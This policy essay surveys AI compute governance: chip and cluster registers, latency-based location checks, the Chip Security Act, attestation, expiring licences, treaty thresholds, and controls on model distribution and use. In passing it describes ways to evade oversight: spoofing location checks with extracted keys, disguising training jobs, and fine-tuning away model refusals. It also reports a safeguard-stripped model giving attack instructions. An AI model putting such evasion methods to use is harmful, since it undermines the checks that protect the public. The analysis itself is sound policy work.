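An inspector can't tell from a computer's case who has owned the chips inside, where they have been or what they have computed. Several proposals would put that information in official registers or build it into the chips. Samar Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, compares twenty such mechanisms in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* and rates the readiness of each on a four-point scale. "Currently deployable" means that working systems exist, and "near-term" means that a mechanism needs engineering but no basic research. Mechanisms that "require R&D" are plausible but have no working prototype, and "speculative" ones are only ideas. The ratings are Ansari's own reading of published work, and secret work inside chip companies could be further ahead.

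### Registers of chips and clusters

The simplest proposal is a register of owners. The maker would give every advanced chip a unique number, and each owner would report when they sell, move or destroy it, much as car owners do. The register would show who should have each chip, but not what the chip is doing. Ansari rates the proposal near-term. Registration could start at the factory, because fewer than two dozen plants made advanced chips in 2023.

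A register could also include graphics cards, which already have serial numbers, but it would be hard to keep accurate. People buy tens of millions of cards and over a billion phones a year, and they often resell them privately. Much of a register of gaming cards would soon be wrong because it would depend on owners reporting these sales, whereas a register of data-centre chips would deal mostly with companies that already keep inventories.

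A government can also register clusters, which are groups of chips that work together. President Biden's 2023 executive order set a reporting threshold of 10^20 operations a second for clusters with fast links between their chips. That is about 100,000 H100s at their 16-bit speed. Ansari rates such reporting duties as currently deployable, although nobody has tested how accurate the reports would be if owners wanted to mislead the government.

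Large clusters show up in electricity records and infrared images, but sixteen H100s draw only about 11 kilowatts, no more than a home charger for an electric car. Officials would need sales records or a tip-off to find a cluster that small.

Cloud companies can report on rented clusters from their billing records. They can also use software that flags likely AI training jobs from their power use and network traffic. Ansari cites tests in which such software was right 95% of the time across ten model designs. Even at that accuracy, most flags would be wrong if only a small share of jobs were AI training. Suppose 100 of a company's 10,000 jobs are AI training. Software that is right 95% of the time about both kinds of job would flag 95 of the training jobs and 495 of the others, so about five in six flags would be wrong. A flag could therefore justify questioning the customer, but not a penalty.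 Customers could also disguise their training jobs, and nobody has systematically tested how well the software detects disguised jobs.

### Finding a chip by the speed of light

Location verification tests whether a chip is still roughly where its buyer promised to keep it. The usual design relies on "landmark" servers, whose positions the checking authority knows:

1. A landmark server sends the chip a random number.
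2. The chip signs the number with a secret key that its maker built in, and returns it.
3. The server checks the signature and measures how long the round trip took.

A signal covers about 200 km of optical fibre per millisecond, and it has to travel both ways, so:

maximum distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

If a chip replies to a server within 10 milliseconds, it is within about 1,000 km of that server. For a server in Kuala Lumpur, this rules out China, because even Hainan, the nearest province, is almost 1,900 km away. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,500 km away, would take at least 25 milliseconds to reply over fibre. Radio signals travel about one and a half times as fast as signals in fibre, so a smuggler with a radio link could extend the range to 1,500 km, which is still short of Hainan.

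A smuggler can delay a chip's answer but can't make it arrive faster than the signal can travel. A fast answer is therefore good evidence that the chip is nearby, while a slow one may only mean that the network was busy. The method also works less well near a border. Guangzhou is about 800 km from Hanoi, so a chip there could answer a server in Hanoi within 10 milliseconds. The authority would have to require an answer within a millisecond or two, which few ordinary connections could manage.

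The check reveals the chip's identity and its rough distance from the server, but not its exact position or the data it is processing, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Researchers have demonstrated it on H100s. Ansari describes the software version as near-term but says versions with strong protection against tampering require R&D.

Estimates of the cost of landmark servers vary, but all are low for this industry. Ansari cites under $1 million over several years for a few dozen servers. Transformer reports an estimate of 100 to 500 servers at $25,000 each a year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million in total. At roughly $30,000 a chip, even $12.5 million would buy only about 400 H100s.

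If someone extracted a chip's secret key, a computer left behind in Malaysia could answer location checks in its place. Disconnecting the chip from the internet would be a simpler way to avoid the checks. Officials would then know that the chip was missing, but not where it was. They could block the buyer's next order, but Erich Grunewald, who researches compute governance, told Transformer that smugglers typically buy through shell companies that later disappear.

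The method could in principle work on a gaming card with a built-in key. A home connection can easily add 10 milliseconds of delay, which adds 1,000 km to the possible distance, so the result might show little more than which part of the world the card is in. That could matter for export controls, but it doesn't reveal which model the owner runs.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would make checks of this general kind compulsory for exported chips. It passed its first committee on 26 March 2026, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). In early December, congressional leaders agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill with few changes, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The Act had not become law at that point, but it probably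 will, because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

The bill's sponsor, Huizenga (2026), offered a version of it for the defence bill in June as *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*. This version would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered chip that leaves the country or changes hands abroad. The department could choose location pings, periodic audits at the buyer's site, signed statements from a trusted company that it still has all its chips, or another method that works. It could also set different requirements for different regions. The department could therefore implement the Act without requiring location pings, although people often describe it as a tracking law.

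The Act covers export-controlled advanced chips and servers, but only those designed or marketed for data centres. It therefore includes the H100, the H200 and the small L4 server card, but not the RTX 5090 gaming card or the Jetson modules for robots. An earlier text from the House Select Committee on China defined covered chips by their export class, which would probably have covered the RTX 5090. Chips inside the United States are also exempt, so the Act would apply to a Malaysian university importing eight H100s but not to an American university with the same chips.

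Huizenga's text states that nothing in it directs the department to require a kill switch, physical changes to hardware for location checks, or a feature that disables a chip outside a permitted area. It allows the department to record the location and current user of every covered chip abroad. If the department used that power, the United States would have an ownership register of exported AI chips.

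Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, disclaims any legal expertise but makes several reasonable criticisms of the committee's version. Rehman argues that audits should be random or at short notice, as some nuclear inspections are, because a buyer who knows the date can move chips beforehand, and that the record of chips should be compulsory, since a later treaty could use it. The deadlines are also long. The department has two years to assess better mechanisms and up to two more to require them, so stronger protection might not arrive until four years after enactment. The June text is also weaker than the committee's version because it permits, but no longer requires, a rule that failed checks be reported to the government.

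The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chip companies including Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. That objection is now much weaker. Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia's staff privately told him that they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm his account. But in the week of the agreement on the defence bill, Nvidia announced that it would require specialist AI chip rental companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Eastland reports that this software can track chips' locations for US government audits.

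The industry's other objection is that foreign customers may not trust a chip that reports to the US government, and that some could turn to China's Huawei instead. Transformer noted in 2025 that Huawei was still far behind in quality and scale, which limited the risk at the time. The Act also lets the Commerce Department waive its requirements if they burden American competitiveness too much.

### Proving what a chip has done

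A regulator can know where a chip is without knowing whether it is training a model. Attestation could help, because it lets a device sign a statement about itself or its work. Nvidia builds a secret key into each H100. When the chip starts, it checks that its basic software carries a valid signature, and it can then sign a report on its state for an outsider to verify. Cloud companies already use this to assure customers that their data is protected. Ansari classes regulation built on these commercial systems as near-term.

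Attesting a whole training run is much harder. Ideally a developer could prove that a run stayed below 10^25 FLOP, left out a prohibited dataset or included a safety test, without showing anyone the model. Ansari says this requires R&D. The protected modes he reviewed worked on single chips, whereas frontier training uses thousands.

Another approach is to keep a log that inspectors can test. During training, the chips regularly save a snapshot of the weights and record a digital fingerprint of it. An inspector later picks two neighbouring snapshots, repeats the training from the first and checks that it produces the second. The inspector has to repeat only a sample of the original computation, but the developer and the inspector need a computer they both trust, and nobody has proved that the method is secure against cheating.

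A regulator could also meter the chip directly. The H100 has operation counters, but engineers designed them to find faults, and software can access them, so a determined owner might falsify the count. A stronger design puts a "guarantee processor" in a tamper-proof case with the AI chip, where it checks everything that goes in or out. No one has built a working version. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes that chips report their computation to their custodian and directly to an international agency, which could lower the legal limit as algorithms improve.

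Some phone and PC processors also have protected areas that could sign reports, though researchers have repeatedly found flaws in them. A larger problem with home computers is that the owner can run the model outside the protected area. Attestation is useful to someone who wants to prove good behaviour, such as a company facing an inspection, but a fraudster with a laptop has no reason to use it unless the chip will not work without it.

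### Licences that expire

A time-limited operating licence would give a chip an allowance of operations or an expiry date, and a regulator would have to sign a new one before it ran out. In a design by James Petrie, a compute security researcher, thousands of small security blocks each control an essential part of the chip, and they stop the chip from working properly when the allowance reaches zero. Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. A milder scheme from RAND would cut an unlicensed chip to 1% of its normal performance.

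A licence need not reveal much about the owner's work, but it gives whoever signs it great power over the owner. Ansari says the hardware needs research and development, and he calls remote disablement politically speculative. He cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years and that another four years would pass before enough of the new chips were in use.

In 2021 Nvidia roughly halved the speed at which some new gaming cards could mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum, so that miners would leave more of them for gamers. The company soon released a driver that accidentally removed the limit from one card, and by 2022 mining programs could bypass it completely. A licence built into the silicon would be harder to defeat. But owners can work on their cards at home for as long as they like, and once one person finds a way round a restriction, thousands of others can copy it.

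Ansari argues that imperfect protection is enough if breaking it costs companies and criminal groups more than obeying the rules, and if a state that tampers with its own chips leaves traces for inspectors to find. This is a sensible standard for data centres, but it doesn't work for private homes, because no government is likely to send inspectors to look for tampered graphics cards there.

| Mechanism | What it would show | Ansari's rating | Use on home hardware |
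|---|---|---|---|
| Register of chips | Declared owner and location | Near-term | Possible, but soon out of date |
| Register of clusters | Who has many chips in one place | Reporting is currently deployable | Would rarely apply |
| Location verification | Greatest possible distance from a known server | Near-term in software | Possible with a built-in key, but imprecise |
| Attestation of workloads | Computation, data or tests used in training | Requires R&D | Owner can avoid the protected area |
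| Expiring licences | Whether the chip has permission to run | Requires R&D | Needs new chips and regular renewal |

### The sixteen-chip limit

The strictest detailed proposal relies on several of these mechanisms. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would limit how much computation anyone could use for training. An international authority would monitor training runs above 10^22 FLOP, a tenth of the European Commission's threshold for general-purpose models. Those runs could use only training techniques on an approved list. The treaty would also ban using more than 10^23 FLOP to train an existing model further.

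Owners would have to register any cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing power or more than 1,280 GB of memory, the amount in 16 H100s. The 2023 executive order's computing-power threshold was more than 6,000 times as high. The examples below use the TPP figures from the section on export controls and assume, like the European Commission, that chips reach half their peak speed.

| Owner | H100-equivalents | Memory | Must register? | Time to reach 10^22 FLOP |
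|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home user with one RTX 5090 | 0.4 | 32 GB | No | About 18 months |
| University laboratory with eight H100s | 8 | 640 GB | No | About a month |
| Small company with eight B200s | 18 | About 1,440 GB | Yes | About two weeks |

The home user would need about 40 gaming cards to pass the limit, while the small company exceeds it with a single server. The laboratory wouldn't have to register its chips, but a training run of more than a month would need monitoring, and the authority would have to rely on the laboratory to report the run.

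The memory limit could apply to some hobbyists' computers. In 2025 Apple sold a desktop computer with up to 512 GB of memory that its graphics processor could use, and hobbyists link these machines to run large open models. Three machines with 512 GB each have more total memory than 16 H100s, though they are far slower. If the treaty counts this as accelerator memory, a hobbyist who links three of them could have to register them as a cluster.

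The limit would also apply unevenly to decentralised training. Each participant in Covenant-72B was expected to have at least eight B200s, so each would have had to register. Training Pluralis-8B took 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP, enough to require monitoring, but it ran mostly on consumer cards that would be exempt individually. The treaty's definition includes a "networked cluster", which might cover all 330 computers in the Pluralis run together. Even then, someone would have to register a group whose members joined and left hundreds of times.

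Even this treaty would not restrict most local AI. Fine-tuning the 8-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens takes less than 1/20,000 of the computation that triggers monitoring. The treaty is meant to stop people from building much more powerful systems, and it would do little about the fraud and fake images that small models already make possible.

### Whether old chips will fade away

Mechanisms that need new hardware leave out every chip people already own. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues that this is a real limitation but not a fatal one. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, thinks that restricting open-weight models drives people towards unsupervised tools and makes poorer countries more dependent on foreign cloud companies. He would leave the models open and govern the hardware, starting with three rules:

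1. Chips sign a record of every training run above a certain amount of computation.
2. The most capable models run only as verified single copies, so that nobody can duplicate them secretly.
3. Chips check in with an authority at regular intervals and lose some of their abilities if they miss a check.

Gomes compares this to the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and to the end of leaded petrol. In both cases, governments set stricter standards for new production and accepted a transition of several years. He argues that if every new AI accelerator can attest to its work, the ungoverned share of the world's computing power will shrink as new chips spread.

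Old chips' share of total computing power would probably shrink. If the total doubled every year after the rule began and nobody threw an old chip away, old chips would provide an eighth of it after three years and about 3% after five. That might well be enough for a treaty meant to stop the largest training runs, which need huge numbers of the newest chips.

But many of the dangers in this field depend on the number of old chips, not on their share of the total. A thousand old H100s can train the 8-billion-parameter model in seventeen days, however many new chips exist elsewhere, and one old gaming card can run it. Chips also remain usable for years, unlike petrol, which is gone once burned. Gomes gives no figures for how long chips last. Nvidia launched the V100 in 2017, and Puri could still price second-hand ones in 2026. If owners retired 15% of their remaining old chips each year, about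 a fifth would still be in use after ten years. Those chips would also become more useful, because the small models they can run improve each year.

The stock of ungoverned chips will also be much larger by the time such a rule could begin. On the timetable Ansari cites, the first governed chips might appear between late 2027 and 2030. If ungoverned computing power doubles every year until then, the world would have roughly three to sixteen times as much of it as it has now.

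Chips made outside the scheme are a further problem. Gomes accepts that his plan depends on a few companies, mainly Nvidia and TSMC, and suggests rewarding them with easier access to export markets. A country that makes its own chips to avoid foreign control would still have little reason to join. Transformer reported in 2025 that China was trying to triple its production of AI chips within a year. Ansari estimates that chip manufacturing will stay concentrated enough to enforce such rules until between 2032 and 2036. The mechanisms will not be ready until about 2032 to 2034, so even a short delay could make them too late. Home devices are even harder to regulate, because Apple, Qualcomm, AMD, Intel and many others design chips that can run small models.

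Gomes offers a partial solution for devices that stay offline. A chip can check its licence without a connection, someone can deliver a new licence by hand, and the chip can slow down if its licence expires. A military base could use this system. A rural clinic that uses an offline computer to read chest X-rays would take a bigger risk, since a late delivery could leave it without a working machine.

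An offline licence also has to allow enough computation for ordinary use. An RTX 5090 running at half speed for a year performs about 6.6 × 10^21 operations, nearly 14,000 times as many as it takes to fine-tune the 8-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens. Any allowance large enough for a busy owner would therefore be much more than enough to remove a model's safeguards.

Gomes's own evidence illustrates the same difficulty. He criticises the AI Act because dangerous fine-tuning takes too little computation to reach its thresholds, citing an experiment in which Qi and colleagues weakened a model's safeguards with ten examples for less than $0.20. A run that small would also fall below any practical threshold in his first rule. He also worries about people running models on ordinary computers, but his argument about replacing old stock concerns data-centre accelerators. His second rule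 is a long way from working. One system he cites for it took 0.7 seconds to move protected programs with up to 16 KB of stored state between machines. The 8-billion-parameter model takes up 4 GB even at 4 bits per weight, 250,000 times as much.

### Does governing AI chips mean governing all computing?

Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, objects to the whole approach. He argues that AI compute is "just distributed computing" and that the same chips, networks and software have many other uses. A government that wanted to control AI as a general capability would therefore need total control over distributed computing, which he considers unrealistic at best. Ansari calls this the strongest sceptical position in the literature and thinks supporters of compute governance have to answer it.

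Proposals usually exempt small owners, since a government can watch the few thousand largest clusters without watching every computer. The 2023 executive order would have affected only companies with about 100,000 H100s, the Chip Security Act leaves out gaming cards, and even Scher and colleagues leave out a laboratory with eight H100s. Mueller's claim is too strong as an objection to these rules, because the largest clusters are very different from ordinary computers and their owners can afford the paperwork.

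The exemptions are hard to keep, though, if the aim is to prevent anyone from reaching a certain level of capability. According to the earlier estimate for training thresholds, better algorithms have the same effect as doubling the training budget every nine months. To hold capability constant at that rate, a regulator would have to halve a limit of 16 H100-equivalents every nine months. The limit would fall to one H100 after three years and to 0.4 after four, when a single RTX 5090 would need registration.

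This helps explain why Scher and colleagues want a list of approved training techniques as well as limits on chips. If algorithms improve more slowly, the limits can stay unchanged for longer. But the authority would then be regulating research, and Mueller could fairly reply that this brings the authority closer to the total control he describes. Low-communication training also makes the limits harder to maintain, because it lets people combine exempt computers.

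### Privacy, security and ownership

A government could learn a good deal about who is computing, and on what scale, from a register of chips or a record of when they check in. Ansari cites warnings from Sastry and colleagues that such tools could threaten personal privacy, leak commercial secrets and help oppressive governments. He thinks engineering can reduce the conflict between verification and confidentiality but not remove it, since stronger proof of what someone has computed usually requires more information about the computation. Vipra goes further in a 2024 paper cited by Gomes, arguing that governments with effective controls could shut down computing they found inconvenient, and that powers introduced for one purpose would probably spread to others.

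The mechanisms carry very different risks. A location ping reveals little about the owner's work and can't stop a chip from running. A remote licence can shut a chip down, which makes it a target for attackers. Someone who stole the signing key, or blocked renewals for long enough, might be able to stop a country's hospitals and banks from using their own servers. Nvidia has publicly rejected kill switches and hidden access in its chips.

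A buyer who needs regular permission to use a chip has something closer to a lease than to ownership. For an importing country, the permission might have to come from a foreign government. Ansari expects many states to refuse this, and he quotes a paper in which Petrie and colleagues admit that fully automatic checks on chips would seem like "a violation of sovereignty".

Gomes proposes that several parties should have to sign any order to restrict a chip, as with the controls on some nuclear weapons, so that no government or company could do it alone. Every action would go into a log that outsiders could audit, the rules would expire unless governments renewed them, and civil society groups would have seats on the oversight body. These are good principles, but shared control of chips is the only mechanism that Ansari rates as purely speculative. Nobody has built a prototype or settled what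 happens if one of the signatories stops responding.

Exempting small owners would protect most people from these risks more reliably than any of those safeguards, because a household that never has to register or renew has no record that could leak or licence it could lose. The exemption would also leave hobbyists, private users and fraudsters with gaming cards outside the scheme.

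## Proposals aimed at distribution, use and local communities

Even where graphics cards are not registered, governments and companies can act on how people obtain AI models, what software they run them with, and uses that may affect other people. None of this requires knowing where the chips are. In *Local AI Governance* (2025), Bahrad Sokhansanj, a Drexel University engineer who also practises law, reviews these options. He argues that most AI policy rests on an unstated assumption that AI runs in a data centre officials can find, and that a company can monitor what happens inside it.

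### Safeguards that stay on the server

A company that runs a model on its own servers can train it to refuse dangerous requests, add hidden instructions, filter its inputs and outputs, watch for suspicious customers and fix a weakness for all users at once. A person who downloads a model gets only one of these safeguards, the trained refusals, and cheap fine-tuning can remove them.

In May 2025 Sokhansanj sent unsafe requests to local models on a MacBook and to models on cloud services. When he asked for election disinformation, the cloud services refused, except that the French company Mistral's chatbot complied for an American election but not a French one. The local models mostly complied. When he asked about violently overthrowing a government, most of the local models refused as well. The exception was a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 modified to remove its safeguards, which gave instructions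 for attacking buildings.

Sokhansanj doesn't claim this was a rigorous test. He compared different models as well as different places to run them, so the results can't show how much protection the servers added. They do suggest that trained refusals keep working offline until somebody removes them.

His other concern is that outsiders cannot see how a local model is used. To find out whether someone is analysing private records or making deepfakes, the authorities would have to monitor personal computers, which he considers impractical and a violation of people's rights. Some developers try to control use through licences that forbid harassment or misinformation. But copyright may not protect weights, and companies usually enforce such terms by cutting off a customer's access, which they cannot do when the model runs on the user's own computer.

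Sokhansanj admits that the evidence on local misuse is limited. Most researchers have studied closed models, and local misuse is hard to trace, so he extrapolates from AI risks in general.

### Six proposals that rely on cooperation

Sokhansanj offers three technical and three policy proposals as a starting point. One technical proposal concerns provenance, or information about where a picture, recording or text came from. He opposes compulsory labels for local AI because they would expose people who need anonymity, such as people writing about politics under a repressive government. He proposes that open-source developers agree on voluntary labels and enforce them through peer review, reputation and moderation. He concedes that this needs constant coordination, good incentives and tools that people trust, and that labels achieve little unless most people use them. Fraudsters won't label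 their output, so a missing label would prove nothing. The scheme is more useful to a newspaper that wants to prove a photograph is its own.

He also proposes "ethical runtime environments", a layer of software around a local model that enforces limits set by its user. A parent could restrict what a child sees, and a researcher working on dangerous biology could keep a log of every answer. The software would check that nobody had secretly altered the model, and if an answer crossed a limit, it would pause the model until the user allowed it to continue. He concedes that the extra layer would slow large models down and that people will avoid it if it is awkward to use. Users could also switch it off, so it would only protect people who want protection. One example is a clinic worried about downloading a tampered model, a risk that a register of chips would not reduce.

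Open-source projects offer a chance to spot trouble earlier because they publish their code, error reports and often their training data. One research group has written software that looks for ethical violations in the public descriptions of projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Sokhansanj proposes using such tools to give early warnings and to certify responsible projects. He concedes that developers may see this monitoring as surveillance that abuses their openness, so he wants them to run it themselves. However, a group that expects objections could avoid the monitoring by working in private.

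On policy, he borrows the idea of polycentric governance from the political economist Elinor Ostrom, who applied it to climate change. Regulators, standards bodies, model repositories, trade unions and professional associations would each make rules where they have influence and copy what works elsewhere. He concedes that coordination would be expensive, enforcement would be uneven, companies might capture the weaker bodies, and people with bad intentions could go wherever the rules were loosest.

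He wants the people affected by AI to help write those rules. One of his models is Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which academics and the public helped design and which federal agencies must use before they deploy AI. Another is an air-quality project in which residents helped decide where to put the sensors and which readings mattered. A neighbourhood could use a similar process to reject AI surveillance. He concedes that participation takes money and lasting commitment, and that separate communities may duplicate each other's work or respond too slowly. Communities could also refuse a firm permission to put cameras on a street, but their decisions would have little force against anyone who needs nothing from them, such as a fraudster working at home.

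Sokhansanj's last proposal is a liability safe harbour, which protects people from lawsuits if they took specified precautions. Ohio already has one for organisations that suffer a data breach despite reasonable security. He would protect developers who test and document their models, and users who follow the safety guidance. He hopes people who no longer fear a lawsuit will talk about problems instead of hiding them.

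Sokhansanj leaves open who decides which precautions are enough. California's SB 813, as introduced in early 2025, offered protection to model developers that submitted to oversight by private bodies chosen by the state's attorney general. He asks who would sit on those bodies and whether the largest AI companies would dominate them. A safe harbour appeals only to people who expect to be sued, so it could reassure a small company that adapts models for hospitals but gives an anonymous uploader no reason to behave differently.

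### Release, hosting, app stores and employers

Companies along the route from developer to user can act without waiting for volunteers. The developer has the most control, since it can test a model and decide not to publish the weights. In July 2025 OpenAI postponed its open-weight gpt-oss models to run more safety tests, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, pointed out that published weights can't be recalled. In April 2024 Microsoft withdrew its WizardLM-2 model soon after release because the team had skipped a required test for toxic output, but users had already copied it and posted it elsewhere.

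Hosting sites can remove a model, but they have the same problem with copies. In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models designed to imitate real people after pressure from payment companies. By July, the news site 404 Media had found more than 5,000 of them that users had re-uploaded to Hugging Face. The ban still had some value, because a model that is harder to find will probably attract fewer casual users.

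Under California's AB 853, from 1 January 2027 hosting sites must not "knowingly make available" a generative AI system that doesn't add the disclosures the state requires (Emerging Technology Observatory, *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)*). According to Mayer Brown (2025), this applies to any website or application that lets Californians download the code or weights of such a system, even free of charge. The required disclosures are a hidden marker in AI-generated images, video and audio, and a visible label if the user wants one.

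The word "knowingly" matters a great deal for a site with too many models to examine. It also gives the site a reason not to look too closely. Once the model is on someone's computer, that person may be able to delete the code that adds the marker, or use another program to strip it from the finished picture.

App stores can block an app much more easily than a model. In February 2025 DeepSeek suspended new downloads of its chatbot app in South Korea after the country's privacy regulator raised concerns about personal data. People who already had the app could keep using it, and anyone could still download DeepSeek's open models from Hugging Face and run them without sending the company any data. Running the models that way would have met the regulator's main concern better than the suspension did.

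The maker of an operating system can go further and decide which programs a device will run. Google announced in August 2025 that certified Android phones would only install apps from developers who had verified their identity, starting in four countries in September 2026. It later promised a way for experienced users to install apps from unverified developers at their own risk. This check identifies an app's developer, but it doesn't examine models the user later loads into the app. An operating system could refuse to open files that match the digital fingerprint of a banned model, but changing a single weight in the model would change the fingerprint. People can also install a different operating system on most PCs.

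Employers have more power over the computers they own. Microsoft's Recall, released in April 2025, takes regular pictures of the screen and uses AI on the computer to make them searchable. On computers that an employer manages, Recall stays off unless the IT department allows it. The department can also restrict a laptop to approved programs, even when it is offline. In February 2025, the Australian government, acting as an employer, ordered its agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their devices. These measures don't prevent a worker from taking documents home and giving them to a model on a private computer.

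### Controls that need a provider's server

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a companion to the hardware review described in the previous section, rates twenty ways to govern a model while it is running. Ansari studied the documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon and found that fifteen of the twenty already have a commercial basis, though not necessarily one reliable enough for a regulator. His ratings apply to commercial services, and he treats local use as a gap in their coverage. The last column below is inferred from his descriptions.

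| Control | With a provider's server | On a user's own device |
|---|---|---|
| Customer identity | The provider links each request to an account | There is no account |
| Limits on use | The provider caps requests or restricts them to a region | The owner decides |
| Suspension | The provider cuts off a customer | Nobody outside can do this |
| Output filter | The provider blocks harmful answers | The owner can install a filter or remove it |
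| Limits on what an AI agent may do | The provider or customer sets permissions | The owner sets permissions |
| Visible reasoning | The customer can often read the model's working, or a summary | The owner can read it, but nobody else can |
| Results of capability tests | The provider can publish them | They describe the published model, not a changed copy |

Ansari explains that retraining a model can remove the refusals in its weights but doesn't affect a separate filter or a provider's power to suspend an account. However, someone running a model on their own computer at home controls both the weights and the filter. A nurse using a hospital's laptop may be able to use the model but not change the filter. On-device controls are therefore useful where the owner and the user are different people, such as employers and staff or parents and children, but do little when the owner is the person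 causing harm.

Even when a model runs on a provider's server, controls quickly become less effective as users become more skilled. Ansari judges thirteen of the twenty controls adequate against a user with few resources, six against a moderately capable one and three against one with the resources of a state. None is adequate against a state that runs the models on its own servers. Some ordinary crimes are also hard to filter. Puri points out that a script for telephone fraud can look much like one for honest telemarketing.

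Server controls also reduce lawful users' privacy. Google's cloud platform keeps prompts and answers for 60 days for some of the most capable models, regardless of how the model's developer handles such data. Ansari thinks monitoring individual requests is legally closer to communications surveillance than to financial reporting. Yet he argues that use is the only stage at which much of the world has real influence over AI, because most computing power is in a few countries. Running AI locally reduces that influence.

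For models on home computers, he falls back on governing the hardware, but because of the exemptions for small owners, neither system would cover someone with a gaming graphics card.

### Punishing harmful use

A law against harmful uses of AI applies regardless of the hardware. Fraud is a crime whether the criminal clones a voice on a rented server or an old laptop. The American TAKE IT DOWN Act, signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people, including AI fakes, without their consent. The maximum sentence is two years in prison if the victim is an adult. Since May 2026, online platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request.

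This kind of rule places almost no burden on people who run models lawfully, and it doesn't become outdated as models get smaller. Investigators also don't need to monitor private computers, because most of these harms become visible when the output reaches someone else. In one American case, prosecutors accused a Wisconsin man of using Stable Diffusion, an open image model, to make sexual images of children. Instagram had reported his account for distributing them.

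The same case shows how hard it can be to punish people for material they keep at home. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed the charge that the man had possessed the images, citing a Supreme Court decision that protects the private possession of obscene material. The judge allowed the charges of producing and distributing them to proceed, and prosecutors appealed the dismissal.

British ministers took a different approach that month. They announced plans to make it an offence, punishable by up to five years in prison, to possess AI tools designed to generate child sexual abuse images. The offence would cover a file stored on a computer, even if the computer was offline. A possession offence suits a tool built for one criminal purpose, but it would work poorly for a general model that can write both fraudulent emails and ordinary ones.

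Penalties come after the harm, and they work only if the police can identify and reach the person responsible. A fraudster in another country may never face a court. Punishment afterwards is also a weak safeguard against an attack that could kill thousands of people.

### Using the time before a capability spreads

Another approach is to accept that a capability will spread and to reduce the damage it can do. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) define adaptation as reducing the expected negative effects of a given capability at a given level of spread. They expect it to become more important because controlling who has AI blocks useful work and gets harder as the number of developers grows.

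Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, wrote *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* in response to a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. They proposed keeping dangerous models away from malicious people by tracking chips, guarding weights and building safeguards into models. Toner agrees that misuse could be catastrophic, but objects that the cost of reproducing a dangerous ability falls rapidly after the first model achieves it, even though that first model may need an enormous computer.

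According to Toner, a government can therefore follow the most advanced models by concentrating on the largest computers. But to keep a particular ability away from everyone, such as helping a novice engineer smallpox, it has to watch more and more people with smaller and smaller machines. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less uranium every year, until anyone with a large enough plot of land came under suspicion.

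The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* uses the same comparison to show what such control requires. Even though enriched uranium is a real physical bottleneck, nuclear nonproliferation has taken a treaty, an international agency, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation.

Toner instead proposes using the "adaptation buffer", her term for the period between a clear forecast that an ability is coming and when it becomes widely available. She gives examples of what governments and companies could do in that time, but stresses that she is not an expert in either field.

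In cyber security, they could:

- teach the operators of power grids and other critical services about the attacks to expect, and help them change their practices;
- use the best available models to build defences into common software before attackers have equally good models;
- plan how the economy would recover from a major attack.

In biology, they could:

- screen orders for synthetic DNA and other sensitive materials;
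- develop vaccines and drugs that work against many diseases, and prepare to produce them quickly;
- stockpile protective equipment and detect outbreaks sooner.

These measures don't depend on the attacker's hardware. A company that checks DNA orders can stop a dangerous one even if the customer designed the sequence offline.

The main doubt is whether there is enough time to prepare. Toner writes that an ability often moves from a world-class computing cluster to a gaming chip in only a couple of years. The wait may be shorter, since the measured lag on benchmarks is six to twelve months. If experts foresaw an ability a year before the first model had it, the buffer would last eighteen months to two years. That is long enough to buy masks or train hospital IT staff, but probably not to develop a universal flu vaccine, which researchers have worked on for decades.

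Speeding up software updates looks like one of the better uses of the time. It would shorten the gap that the Firefox attacks described earlier relied on, and would help against all attackers, whether or not they use AI.

Toner suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay publishing the weights of models with new dangerous abilities, which she supports as a limited kind of nonproliferation. They can also forecast better, for example through trials that measure how much a model helps people with the steps of making a biological weapon.

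She doesn't promise that this will be enough. A new technique could suddenly make models that people already have much better at hacking, leaving no buffer, or several threats could arrive together. She also leaves out the danger of people losing control of AI systems, because she is much less confident that society could adapt to that.

Puri also supports resilience but is cautious about how much defensive AI can do. He thinks it may be much easier to design and release a biological weapon with AI than to produce a vaccine and get it to a whole population. Many firms also lack the money and staff to install existing defences. It is already too late to prepare for the fraud and fake images that small models can produce now, though banks and online platforms can still improve their defences.

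### Who carries the burden

| Measure | Who bears the duty | Does it work offline? | Cost to lawful users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary labels and runtime limits | Users and open-source developers | Yes, if the user wants them | Some effort and slower software |
| Oversight of open projects | Developers and volunteer reviewers | Only for work done in public | Some scrutiny of hobby projects |
| Polycentric and community rules | Public bodies, professions and local groups | Where people accept the rules or need permission | Time, and rules that vary by place |
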